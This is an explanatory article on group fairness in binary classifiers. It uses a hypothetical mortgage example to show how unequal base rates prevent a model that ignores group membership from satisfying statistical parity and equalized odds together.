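# Unequal base rates as a cause of unfairness in classifiers that ignore group membership

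## Base rates, error rates and three tests of group fairness

A binary classifier is a rule that takes information about a person and returns a yes or a no. Lenders use classifiers to predict who will repay, courts to predict who will be arrested again, and doctors to predict who has a disease. Most classifiers are now statistical models fitted to records of past cases. Because their predictions help decide who gets a loan or stays in jail, researchers and regulators check whether a classifier treats different groups alike. They usually calculate a rate for each group, such as the share of women and the share of men who get a yes, and compare the two. These tests are called tests of group fairness. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age, is called the sensitive attribute and written S.

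An organisation may try to avoid discrimination by withholding the sensitive attribute from its model, but the results can still differ by group. For example, a bank's model that never receives an applicant's age group may still approve older applicants more often than younger ones. One possible reason is that other facts about the applicants, such as marital status, indicate their age. Another is that older applicants repay more often, so a model with any skill at predicting repayment will tend to approve a larger share of them. A group's base rate, or prevalence, is the share of its members who actually have the outcome being predicted, which here is repayment.

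### The mortgage example

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) works through a case of this kind. A hypothetical bank receives more mortgage applications than its staff can examine, so it uses a model to pick out the applicants who will probably repay on time over, for instance, ten years. The bank then fully examines only those applications before deciding whether to grant each mortgage.

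The bank has records of 8,000 past applicants. Of the 6,000 experienced workers, who have been in the housing market for a long time, 2,000 repaid on time. Of the 2,000 young workers, 200 did, so the base rates are one third and one tenth. Bargh and colleagues suppose that experienced workers repay more often because they have higher incomes and steadier finances, and they treat the young as the disadvantaged group. The figures are not estimates of real repayment.

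In the example, the model at first uses age group, along with education level, income category and marital status. The later discussion assumes a classifier that works independently of age group, meaning that it has the same trade-off between true and false positives in both groups. We can therefore suppose that age group is not one of the model's inputs and is only in the bank's records, where an auditor can use it to sort the results.

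### Five rates from one table

Each past applicant either repaid or did not, and the model returned either a yes or a no. That makes four possible combinations. A true positive (TP) is a yes for someone who repaid, and a false positive (FP) is a yes for someone who did not. A false negative (FN) is a no for someone who repaid, and a true negative (TN) a no for someone who did not. One of the models in the mortgage example produces these counts:

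| | Experienced, repaid | Experienced, did not repay | Young, repaid | Young, did not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,400 (TP) | 1,200 (FP) | 140 (TP) | 540 (FP) |
| No | 600 (FN) | 2,800 (TN) | 60 (FN) | 1,260 (TN) |
| Total | 2,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

Five rates follow from the counts. N stands for the size of the group.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
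| Base rate (p) | share of the group who repay | (TP + FN) / N | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Selection rate (q) | share of the group who get a yes | (TP + FP) / N | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | among those who repay, the share who get a yes | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | among those who do not repay, the share who get a yes | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | among those who get a yes, the share who repay | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.54 | 0.21 |

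The FPR and the PPV are easy to confuse because false positives appear in both, but they have different denominators. The 540 young workers who got a yes and did not repay are 30 per cent of all young workers who did not repay, but 79 per cent of those who got a yes.

This model can be called the equal-error model because its TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Even so, 43 per cent of the experienced get a yes, compared with 34 per cent of the young.

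### Three tests and the complaints behind them

Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the prediction, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. P(A | B) is the probability of A among cases where B holds.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = young) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = experienced)

Demographic parity is violated when people in one group get a yes less often than people in the other, regardless of true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues point out that auditors can therefore apply this test when they have no reliable record of who would have repaid, and several Dutch bodies rely on it. The bank could run it on the day the model returns its answers, whereas it might have to wait ten years to run a test that involves repayment.

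Because the test ignores outcomes, a classifier can pass it while making bad decisions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and still pass as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group.

Their own proposal is equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

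P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = young) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = experienced), for y = 1 and for y = 0

A classifier violates equalized odds when people who behave in the same way have different chances of approval depending on their group. A young worker who would have repaid a loan can object if the model rejects a larger share of the young workers who would repay than of the experienced workers who would. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates and so requires that people who would repay have an equal chance of getting a loan, whatever their group.

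A classifier can satisfy equalized odds while giving nearly all the favorable decisions to one group. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine an employer with 20 male applicants, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, 2 of them qualified. The employer makes offers to eight qualified men and one qualified woman. Half of the qualified people in each group get an offer and no unqualified person does, so the two groups have the same error rates.

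Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = young) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = experienced)

Predictive parity addresses the complaint that the same answer means different things for different people. Under the equal-error model, a little over half of the experienced workers who get a yes repay their loans, compared with only about a fifth of the young workers who get one. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to distrust a yes for a young applicant, and an experienced applicant might suspect that young applicants were held to a lower standard. Predictive parity doesn't take into account people who got a no, so it can't show whether a model turns away applicants in one group who would have repaid.

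The equal-error model thus passes equalized odds and fails the other two tests. When base rates are unequal, an imperfect classifier with any predictive value generally cannot pass all three. Choosing among the tests means deciding what counts as harm. Weerts writes in *Group Fairness Metrics* that comparing selection rates treats the prediction itself as the harm, while comparing error rates treats the mistaken prediction as the harm.

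One can measure how far a classifier misses a test by subtracting one group's rate from the other's or by dividing one by the other. The equal-error model's selection rates are 9 percentage points apart, and the young workers' rate is 78 per cent of the experienced workers'. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), an open-source toolkit for fairness audits, lets the user set the range of ratios that counts as fair. One example given in the paper is the "80% rule", known from discussions of American discrimination law, which the equal-error model narrowly fails.

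### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Many classifiers first give each person a score, often an estimate of the probability of the outcome. The organisation then picks a threshold t, and a score above t becomes a yes. Lowering the threshold can turn a no into a yes but never a yes into a no, so the TPR and FPR each rise or stay the same. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) show in the textbook chapter *Classification* that if both kinds are equally bad, the best threshold on a perfectly estimated probability is one half, and that it rises as false positives become worse relative to false negatives.

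For scores, the relative of predictive parity is calibration within groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define it roughly as follows. Take everyone in a group who received a given score. The share of them for whom the outcome is true should equal the score, and this should hold in each group separately. With R for the score:

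P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = s) = r, for every score r and every group s

If 100 young workers and 100 experienced workers all have a score of 60 per cent, about 60 of each should repay. Kleinberg and colleagues note that without this property, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker definition, in which a score is well calibrated if the outcome is equally likely in both groups at that score, even if the likelihood differs from the score itself. The difference matters little, since relabelling each score with that likelihood turns the weaker property into the stronger one.

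Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity once a threshold is applied. Chouldechova traces this to the distribution of scores, which can differ between groups. Suppose the bank approves applicants who score above 50 per cent, and all of them score either 60 or 90. If half of the approved experienced workers have a 90 but only a tenth of the approved young workers do, then 75 per cent of the first group will repay and 63 per cent of the second, although each score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in both groups. The problem disappears when the model's output has only two values, yes and no, because calibration then requires each to carry the same probability of repayment in both groups.

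### Training data, test data and the people a model is used on

Each of these rates describes a particular set of people, and a model involves at least three such sets. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines training data as the data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and testing data as the data used for an independent evaluation to confirm its expected performance. The third set is the population in use, meaning the people who apply after the bank starts using the model. The 8,000 applicants in the mortgage example are test data. Next year's applicants belong to the population in use, and nobody yet knows which of them will repay.

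The standard theory of machine learning assumes that the training examples come from the same population as the cases the model will later classify. Even when that is true, a rate from test data is an estimate. If the mortgage figures came from a real random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the young workers' TPR of 0.70, based on the 200 who repaid, would extend about 6 percentage points either way. For the experienced workers, 2,000 of whom repaid, it would extend about 2. If the assumption is false, the base rates of next year's applicants may be quite different from one third and one tenth.

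### When a yes is bad news

A positive prediction is welcome to a loan applicant, but in fraud detection or crime prediction it puts a person under suspicion. The error that harms the person is therefore a false negative in lending and a false positive in fraud detection or crime prediction.

Another version of the mortgage example has an FPR of 26 per cent for young workers and 10 per cent for experienced ones. Bargh and colleagues call this favouritism towards the young, because a larger share of the young workers who will not repay are approved. A higher FPR can also harm a group, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, COMPAS does not base its predictions on race. But in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend,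 black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk.

Which errors matter most depends on what a prediction is used for, as well as on its subject. Saleiro and colleagues advise auditors to worry mainly about missed cases when a positive prediction brings help, as it can for people at risk of homelessness, and about false alarms when it brings punishment, as with housing inspections that can end in fines. A prediction of reoffending can lead to either help or punishment. Chouldechova mentions a tool in the American federal courts that is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring a person support.

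Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on which outcome counts as positive. In the mortgage example, the positive outcome was repayment, so applicants who would have repaid but were turned away were false negatives. If the lender builds a model to predict default instead, the same applicants become false positives, although the bank treats them no differently. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion.

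### Three claims

Bargh and colleagues use the mortgage example and the algebra behind it to draw three conclusions about classifiers that ignore the sensitive attribute. They call a classifier unfair if it fails to satisfy statistical parity and equalized odds at the same time.

They claim that such unfairness arises even when the model is independent of the sensitive attribute, and that its only cause is the imbalance in base rates among the people the organisation applies the model to.

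From this they infer that the unfairness is "a form of deployment bias", which means harm that comes from an organisation's use of a model rather than from the data or the way the developers built it.

They direct their claim about audits at legal regimes under which a classifier can pass as fair if it does not differentiate on a ground such as race, sex or religion. They cite the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They argue that an assessment is incomplete if it covers only the model's training and testing, and that the assessor should also find out whether base rates differ among the people on whom the organisation uses the model.

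## What it means for a model to ignore the sensitive attribute

The claims that Bargh and colleagues make are about a model that is "independent" of the sensitive attribute. People use that word, and looser phrases such as "does not differentiate by age", for three different properties:

- The model does not receive the attribute as an input. The usual name for this is blindness.
- Among people with the same true outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group. This is equalized odds.
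- The prediction does not depend on the group at all. This is statistical parity.

Blindness is a property of a model's inputs, so a developer can confirm it by reading the list of variables. A blind model must make the same prediction for two people who differ only in their group. But real groups also differ in income, schooling and many other characteristics, so blindness guarantees neither equalized odds nor statistical parity, which are properties of the model's results.

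### A blind rule that misreads one group

In *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, Morgenstern and Roth (2021) imagine a college that tries to identify talented students from their high school records. Some applicants come from well-resourced suburban schools that offer many college-level Advanced Placement (AP) science courses, and others come from city schools that offer few or none. Taking an AP course is a good sign of talent at the suburban schools but a poor one at the city schools, where few students take them, talented or not.

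Suppose the applicants are as follows, and the college sees only whether each one took an AP course:

| | Suburban, talented | Suburban, not talented | City, talented | City, not talented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took an AP course | 400 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Took none | 100 | 400 | 180 | 190 |

The most accurate rule available to the college is to admit everyone who took an AP course. The true positive rate is 80 per cent for suburban students and 10 per cent for city students, and the false positive rate is 20 per cent for suburban students and 5 per cent for city students. The college admits half of the suburban applicants and 7.5 per cent of the city applicants. The rule does not use the type of school, but it fails both equalized odds and statistical parity.

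Unequal base rates can't cause the unfairness here, because half of each group is talented. The unfairness arises because the same record means different things for city and suburban students. Among students without an AP course, 20 per cent of those from suburban schools are talented, compared with 49 per cent of those from city schools. A college that knew the type of school would treat a city student's lack of an AP course as almost no evidence about talent, and would look for other signs.

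Morgenstern and Roth also give a more extreme case, in which a single yes/no feature always matches the true outcome in the majority, two thirds of the population, and is always the opposite in the minority. The most accurate blind rule predicts the feature's value, so it is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. A rule that used group membership would make no mistakes, and nobody in the majority would get a different prediction. The blind rule still satisfies statistical parity, since it selects half of each group.

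*Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI screening of chest X-rays for tuberculosis, lists groups whose images are harder to interpret at a fixed threshold. People who have had tuberculosis before can have lasting abnormalities that cause false alarms. In people with HIV, the disease can be less visible, so the software misses more cases.

### Proxies

A model that doesn't receive the sensitive attribute may still receive a proxy, a feature that carries information about that attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) mentions ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. In the mortgage example, the length of an applicant's credit history would be a proxy for age.

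Several features that are each weak proxies for the sensitive attribute can together predict it well. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history may reveal it fairly reliably. If developers remove the sensitive attribute from such data and retrain the model, it can reconstruct the attribute from the remaining features and make essentially the same predictions as before. This is called redundant encoding.

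American lenders routinely look for proxies. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the practice. Lenders check whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.

Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, argues that a correlation can miss a proxy that identifies only part of a group, such as a variable that is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for a few people in it. Sharma's test looks for the values of a feature at which members of the group are most concentrated. But it examines one feature at a time, so it is not designed to catch proxies that work only in combination.

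Removing proxies can make a model less accurate, because many of them also help predict the outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses a bank whose system relies on postcodes, and quotes the legal argument that withholding such variables often removes information that is justifiably relevant to the decision. This overlap is hard to avoid when base rates differ. If experienced workers repay more often, a feature that indicates repayment will usually indicate experience too. Even the equal-error model's decisions are a weak proxy for age, since the young make up 21 per cent of approved applicants and 28 per cent of rejected ones. If the bank removed every trace of age from its data, any model using the remaining data would satisfy statistical parity, but would probably be much worse at predicting repayment.

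Proxies can also help the group they reveal. If the model in the admissions example used applicants' postcodes, it could learn that a missing AP course means little in some neighbourhoods. Without postcodes, an accurate model would give a student with no AP course a score of 32 per cent, the average across both kinds of school. That is too high for the suburban students and too low for the city ones. Barocas and colleagues point out more generally that ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within groups, but only if the model can detect which group a person belongs to.

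### One curve, one threshold, two results

Bargh and colleagues define independence by the model's trade-off between true and false positives, not by its inputs. The trade-off must be the same in both groups, which means that the groups have the same ROC curve.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a score's true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis against its false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis, at every possible threshold. A threshold high enough to approve nobody gives the bottom left corner, and one low enough to approve everybody gives the top right. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them. The further the curve rises above the diagonal, the better the score separates people who will repay from people who won't.

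Two groups can have the same ROC curve and still be at different points on it when the bank applies a single threshold. Hardt and colleagues therefore distinguish identical curves, where each threshold gives the same point in both groups, from matching curves, which have the same shape but may need a different threshold in each group to reach a given point. A single threshold is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only when the curves are identical.

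In one example, a person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, the score measures wealth, and one group is richer than the other. Under the example's assumptions, 88 per cent of the richer group and 12 per cent of the poorer group repay, and the two groups' ROC curves match. The results below follow from its formulas. The single threshold for both groups is the level of wealth at which a person has an even chance of repaying.

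| | Richer group: TPR | Richer group: FPR | Poorer group: TPR | Poorer group: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With one threshold for both groups, nearly everyone in the richer group who would repay gets a loan, compared with half of those in the poorer group, because the richer group has higher scores both among people who repay and among people who don't. Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same rate among people who wouldn't. To achieve this, the lender has to set a higher threshold for the richer group and a lower one for the poorer group, so it can no longer ignore group membership.

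Bargh and colleagues consider a model that operates at two points on one curve, but their example of how this could happen is choosing different thresholds for the two groups. When they discuss a shared operating point, they simply choose it for both groups. They don't discuss a single threshold that leads to two different points.

The claim that unequal base rates are the only cause of the unfairness depends on what "independent" means. If it means that the model satisfies equalized odds, any remaining gap in selection rates does come from base rates. If it means only that the model ignores group membership, the claim is false, because the admissions rule fails both tests even when base rates are equal. A shared curve is an intermediate case, because whether the model satisfies equalized odds also depends on how the scores are distributed.

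Real models show the same pattern. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* tested a neural network on a large collection of X-rays, using a single threshold set to give an FPR of 20 per cent across all patients. The ROC curves had similar shapes across racial groups, but the TPR and FPR for Black patients were shifted relative to other groups. The researchers then resampled the test set to correct for differences in race, age and disease prevalence. The shift disappeared for the label "no finding", but smaller shifts remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Because the researchers corrected for all three differences together, we can't tell how much of the shift was due to prevalence.

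Sometimes a score predicts outcomes more accurately for one group than for another. In American credit data from 2003, the score distinguished good risks from bad ones better among white people than among black people. Hardt and colleagues found that with a single threshold for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white people who would not default.

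### Fairness constraints with and without the attribute

A developer who finds such a gap can require the model to reduce it. In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) worked out who gains and who loses from this requirement. They studied the best theoretically possible classifier that keeps the gap between the groups in one chosen rate (the selection rate, TPR or FPR) below a set limit. They assumed that people want a yes, so the disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate before the requirement applies.

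If the model may use the sensitive attribute, the disadvantaged group's rate never falls and the advantaged group's rate never rises. The model does this by lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the advantaged group. The people it adds are less likely to be qualified than those it had already selected, so the disadvantaged group's PPV falls or stays the same. Yang and colleagues note that a loan can harm a borrower who later defaults.

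If the model isn't allowed to use the attribute, either group can gain or lose. The model can't raise the threshold for experienced workers directly, so it raises it for applicants whose features are more typical of experienced workers and lowers it for applicants whose features are more typical of young workers. Some young workers have features more typical of experienced workers, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues call them "masked" candidates.

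Suppose the bank starts from the equal-error model and then rejects 300 applicants with experienced-looking profiles whom that model would have approved. Of these, 280 are experienced and 20 are young. The selection rate falls from 43 to 39 per cent for experienced workers and from 34 to 33 per cent for young ones. The gap shrinks from about 9 points to 6, but no young worker gains approval and 20 lose it. If the bank instead closed the gap only by approving more applicants with young-looking profiles, both groups could gain approvals.

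These results show what can happen but not how often each pattern occurs. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) offers some evidence from tests of bias-reduction methods on tabular data. On the 12 tasks with more than one sensitive attribute, the methods tended to lower the selection rate, TPR and FPR of the most privileged group and raise those of the least privileged. Earlier research on image and language models found that such methods typically made the most privileged group worse off without helping the least privileged.

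### Why organisations keep their models blind

The best argument for ignoring the sensitive attribute is equal treatment. Two loan applicants with the same finances get the same decision, and neither can complain that the bank held their age or race against them. With separate thresholds for each group, the bank would sometimes have to tell a rejected applicant that someone with an identical record was approved because they belonged to another group.

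A lender can ignore race and lose very little profit. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues analysed, a single threshold for all races kept 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, whereas equalized odds kept 80.2 per cent. A lender that ignores race therefore has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group that it currently judges inaccurately.

The law often requires a model to ignore the sensitive attribute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex or age, among other characteristics. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which includes using such a characteristic to make a decision, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice has unequal effects. According to Yang and colleagues, bans on disparate treatment can rule out group-specific thresholds as well as using the attribute as an input.

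A model that ignores the sensitive attribute can still have a disparate impact, and how far American credit law covers this is now in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Black and colleagues point out that courts have so far consistently read the Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact.

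## How unequal base rates break statistical parity

A group's selection rate depends on how often the classifier selects people who have the outcome, how often it selects people who don't, and the proportion of each in the group. A lending classifier can therefore have the same approval rate for repayers in both groups, and the same approval rate for non-repayers in both groups, and still approve a larger share of the group with a higher proportion of repayers.

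### From base rate to selection rate

The equal-error model approves 70 per cent of the 2,000 experienced workers who would repay and 30 per cent of the 4,000 who would not. That makes 1,400 + 1,200 = 2,600 approvals out of 6,000, or 43.3 per cent.

The law of total probability gives the same sum for any group s:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) + P(Y = 0 | S = s) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s)

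With the names already introduced, this becomes

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The identity holds for every binary classifier, fair or not. Collecting the terms in p gives a more useful form:

q = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

A group's selection rate rises linearly with its base rate, from the false positive rate if nobody in the group repaid to the true positive rate if everybody did.

Now suppose that the TPR and the FPR are the same in both groups. Write p₀ and q₀ for the experienced workers and p₁ and q₁ for the young. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes the lone FPR and leaves the gap formula:

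q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

In the equal-error model, the base rates differ by 23.3 percentage points and TPR − FPR is 0.4. The selection rates, 43.3 and 34 per cent, therefore differ by 0.4 × 23.3 = 9.3 points.

McNamara (2019) proved this formula in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. If a classifier has equal error rates across groups and is imperfect but better than chance, TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1, so the gap in selection rates has the same direction as the gap in base rates but is smaller.

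The positive predictive value (PPV), p × TPR / q, also depends on the base rate p. The equal-error model therefore has a PPV of 0.54 for experienced workers but only 0.21 for young ones, who include nine non-repayers for every repayer.

Dutch auditors use a version of statistical parity in which a group that makes up a quarter of the population should make up a quarter of those selected. Bargh and colleagues prove that this test is equivalent to the standard one, and mention an investigation of student grants that used it. Young workers are 25 per cent of the bank's applicants and 21 per cent of those the equal-error model approves. An auditor who has no repayment records sees only that shortfall, and can't tell whether it comes from base rates or from a model that rejects more of the young workers who would repay.

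### Better predictions widen the gap

The gap formula implies that a more accurate model can be further from statistical parity. If the bank improved its model to a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, it would approve 37 per cent of experienced workers and 18 per cent of young ones, and the gap would double to 19 points. A perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its selection rates equal the base rates, 33 and 10 per cent, and the gap is 23 points.

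Hardt and colleagues object that when groups repay at different rates, statistical parity rules out even a predictor that is always right, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Whether they are right depends on why the rates differ, which can't be determined from the rates alone.

When base rates differ, perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds but miss statistical parity by the full difference between those rates. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) is therefore wrong to list the two criteria as incompatible "unless predictions are perfect". That exception applies to the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity.

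An auditor who compares selection rates by their ratio can reach a different verdict from one who compares them by their difference. Suppose the bank becomes stricter and now has a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.05 in both groups. It approves 16.7 per cent of experienced workers and 8.5 per cent of young ones. The difference has fallen from 9.3 to 8.2 percentage points, but the young workers' selection rate has fallen from 78 to 51 per cent of the experienced workers' rate. The model narrowly missed the 80 per cent rule before and now misses it by a wide margin, although the base rates haven't changed and the error rates are still equal across the groups.

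### When the group matters only through the outcome

The gap formula assumes equal error rates, and one kind of population guarantees them. In that population the group affects how likely the outcome is, and the features depend on the outcome, but among people with the same outcome the features don't depend on the group. In symbols, with X for the features:

P(X | Y, S) = P(X | Y)

Suppose the bank knows only whether an applicant has substantial savings. Among applicants who will repay, 70 per cent have such savings, whether they are young or experienced. Among those who won't repay, 30 per cent do, again in both groups. If the bank approves everyone with savings, its error rates are therefore the same for both groups, and so are those of any other rule based on savings alone. The same holds for a longer list of features, and for a score based on them with any threshold, provided that the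 features taken together have the same distribution in both groups among applicants who will repay, and also among those who won't.

The condition is statistical and doesn't require repayment to cause savings. Hardt and colleagues similarly describe equalized odds as allowing the prediction to depend on the group, but only through the outcome. They argue that this encourages developers to look for features that predict the outcome directly and stops them from using group membership as a stand-in for it.

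Real credit data are unlikely to fit the pattern. Bargh and colleagues assume that experienced workers repay more often because they earn more. If so, young workers who will repay probably still earn less than experienced workers who will repay. Medical diagnosis is a better candidate, because a disease may be more common in one group but produce the same signs in everyone. Even there the pattern can fail. For example, tuberculosis is harder to see on the X-rays of people with HIV. The equal-error model is best understood as a controlled case in which only the base rates differ between the groups.

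Small departures from equal error rates aren't enough to achieve statistical parity. McNamara lets each group's TPR and FPR differ from the overall rates by up to a fixed percentage, and proves that the selection gap must lie in a band around the value the formula gives. With overall rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and the mortgage example's base rates, a tolerance of 5 per cent still leaves a gap of more than 5 percentage points. The bank would need a tolerance of at least about 12 per cent to reach statistical parity.

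When error rates differ a lot between groups, base rates may explain little of the gap in approval rates. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use an example in which 40 of 60 orange borrowers and 20 of 40 blue borrowers would repay. The model approves 36 orange borrowers (60 per cent) and 12 blue borrowers (30 per cent). Its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are 0.7 and 0.4 for the orange group, and 0.4 and 0.2 for the blue group. If the blue group had the orange group's TPR and FPR, the model would approve 55 per cent of it. Unequal base rates would then account for 5 points of the 30-point gap. The other 25 arise because, among borrowers with the same outcome, the model approves a smaller share of the blue group than of the orange group.

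### The incompatibility theorem

By Bargh and colleagues' first theorem, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies statistical parity only if the groups' base rates are equal or the classifier's true positive rate equals its false positive rate.

The proof takes one step from the gap formula. Statistical parity means that q₀ − q₁ = 0, so

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Either p₀ = p₁, or TPR = FPR.

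If TPR = FPR, people who will repay are no more likely to be approved than people who won't, so the decision carries no information about repayment. Bargh and colleagues call this a random classifier. Examples include approving everybody, approving nobody, and approving 30 per cent of applicants by lottery. When TPR and FPR both equal x, the selection rate in every group is also x, whatever the base rate.

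Garg and colleagues reached the same result with the same formula six years earlier, and concluded that satisfying both tests is possible but "not particularly useful". In 2019, McNamara had already described the incompatibility as known. Bargh and colleagues acknowledge Garg and colleagues' work, and describe their own contribution as a graphical treatment and its application to legal practice.

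If predictive parity is also required, even a lottery fails. Garg and colleagues show that if a classifier satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, the two groups' PPVs differ by TPR × (p₀ − p₁) / q. For a lottery, TPR and q are equal and cancel, so the PPVs differ by as much as the base rates do. A third of the experienced winners and a tenth of the young winners would repay.

The theorem holds only when there are two outcomes. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into those who pay on time, pay late or default, and its model approves 90, 50 and 10 per cent of them respectively, in both groups. If 40 per cent of experienced workers pay on time, 20 per cent pay late and 40 per cent default, the model approves 36 + 10 + 4 = 50 per cent of them. If the shares among young workers are 20, 60 and 20 per cent, it approves 18 + 30 + 2 = 50 per cent. The selection rates are equal even though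 the groups have different outcomes and the model predicts well and approves people with the same outcome at the same rate in both groups. With only two outcomes, differences in the shares can't offset each other this way.

### Two lines that cross once

Bargh and colleagues' picture has the same axes as a ROC curve. Suppose the bank wants to approve 30 per cent of each group. Many combinations of TPR and FPR would do that, and solving the selection-rate identity for the TPR shows that they form a straight line:

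TPR = q / p − ((1 − p) / p) × FPR

For experienced workers, with a base rate of one third, the line is TPR = 0.9 − 2 × FPR. For young workers, with a base rate of one tenth, it is TPR = 3 − 9 × FPR. Both lines slope downwards because a bank that approves more non-repayers must approve fewer repayers to keep the total at 30 per cent. The young workers' line is steeper because they have nine non-repayers for every repayer, while experienced workers have two. Lowering the FPR by one percentage point therefore frees enough approvals to raise the TPR by nine points among young workers and two among experienced workers.

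The lines cross where both rates are 0.3, because a bank that approves 30 per cent of repayers and 30 per cent of non-repayers approves 30 per cent of any group, whatever its mix of the two. For a selection rate of q, they cross at (q, q). The lines have different slopes, so they cross only once. The bank can therefore have both equal selection rates and equal error rates only at that point, which is on the diagonal of random guessing. Changing the selection rate shifts both lines without changing their slopes, and the crossing point moves along the diagonal.

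Useful classifiers are above the diagonal, where the young workers' line is to the right of the experienced workers' line. If the bank's score has the same ROC curve in both groups, that curve meets the experienced workers' line at a lower TPR and FPR than it meets the young workers' line. To approve 30 per cent of each group, the bank therefore has to use a lower threshold for young workers. Among applicants who will repay, it then approves a larger share of young workers than of experienced ones, and the same is true among those who won't.

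### What happens when a bank forces equal selection rates

Bargh and colleagues compare four versions of the mortgage model, which they call operation points. Point B is the equal-error model, and the other three satisfy statistical parity. The PPVs in the last two columns can be calculated from the other rates.

| Point | TPR, experienced | TPR, young | FPR, experienced | FPR, young | Selection rate, experienced | Selection rate, young | PPV, experienced | PPV, young |
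|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Point A passes both tests but is useless. It rejects 1,400 of the 2,000 experienced workers who would repay, and its approvals are no better than a random draw from the applicants.

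Point C keeps the TPRs equal, so all of the adjustment falls on people who won't repay. Compared with the equal-error model, Point C has the same true positives and fewer false positives in both groups, so it is more accurate and fairer by one test. These gains don't show that the bank can achieve statistical parity without a tradeoff, because Point C requires a model that separates repayers from non-repayers better than the equal-error model does, and the bank can't get one just by changing its approval targets.

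Point D keeps the FPRs equal, so the adjustment changes approvals among people who will repay. The model rejects 55 per cent of the experienced workers who will repay and 20 per cent of the young people who will. Compared with the equal-error model, 500 experienced workers who would have repaid lose approval and 20 young people who would have repaid gain it.

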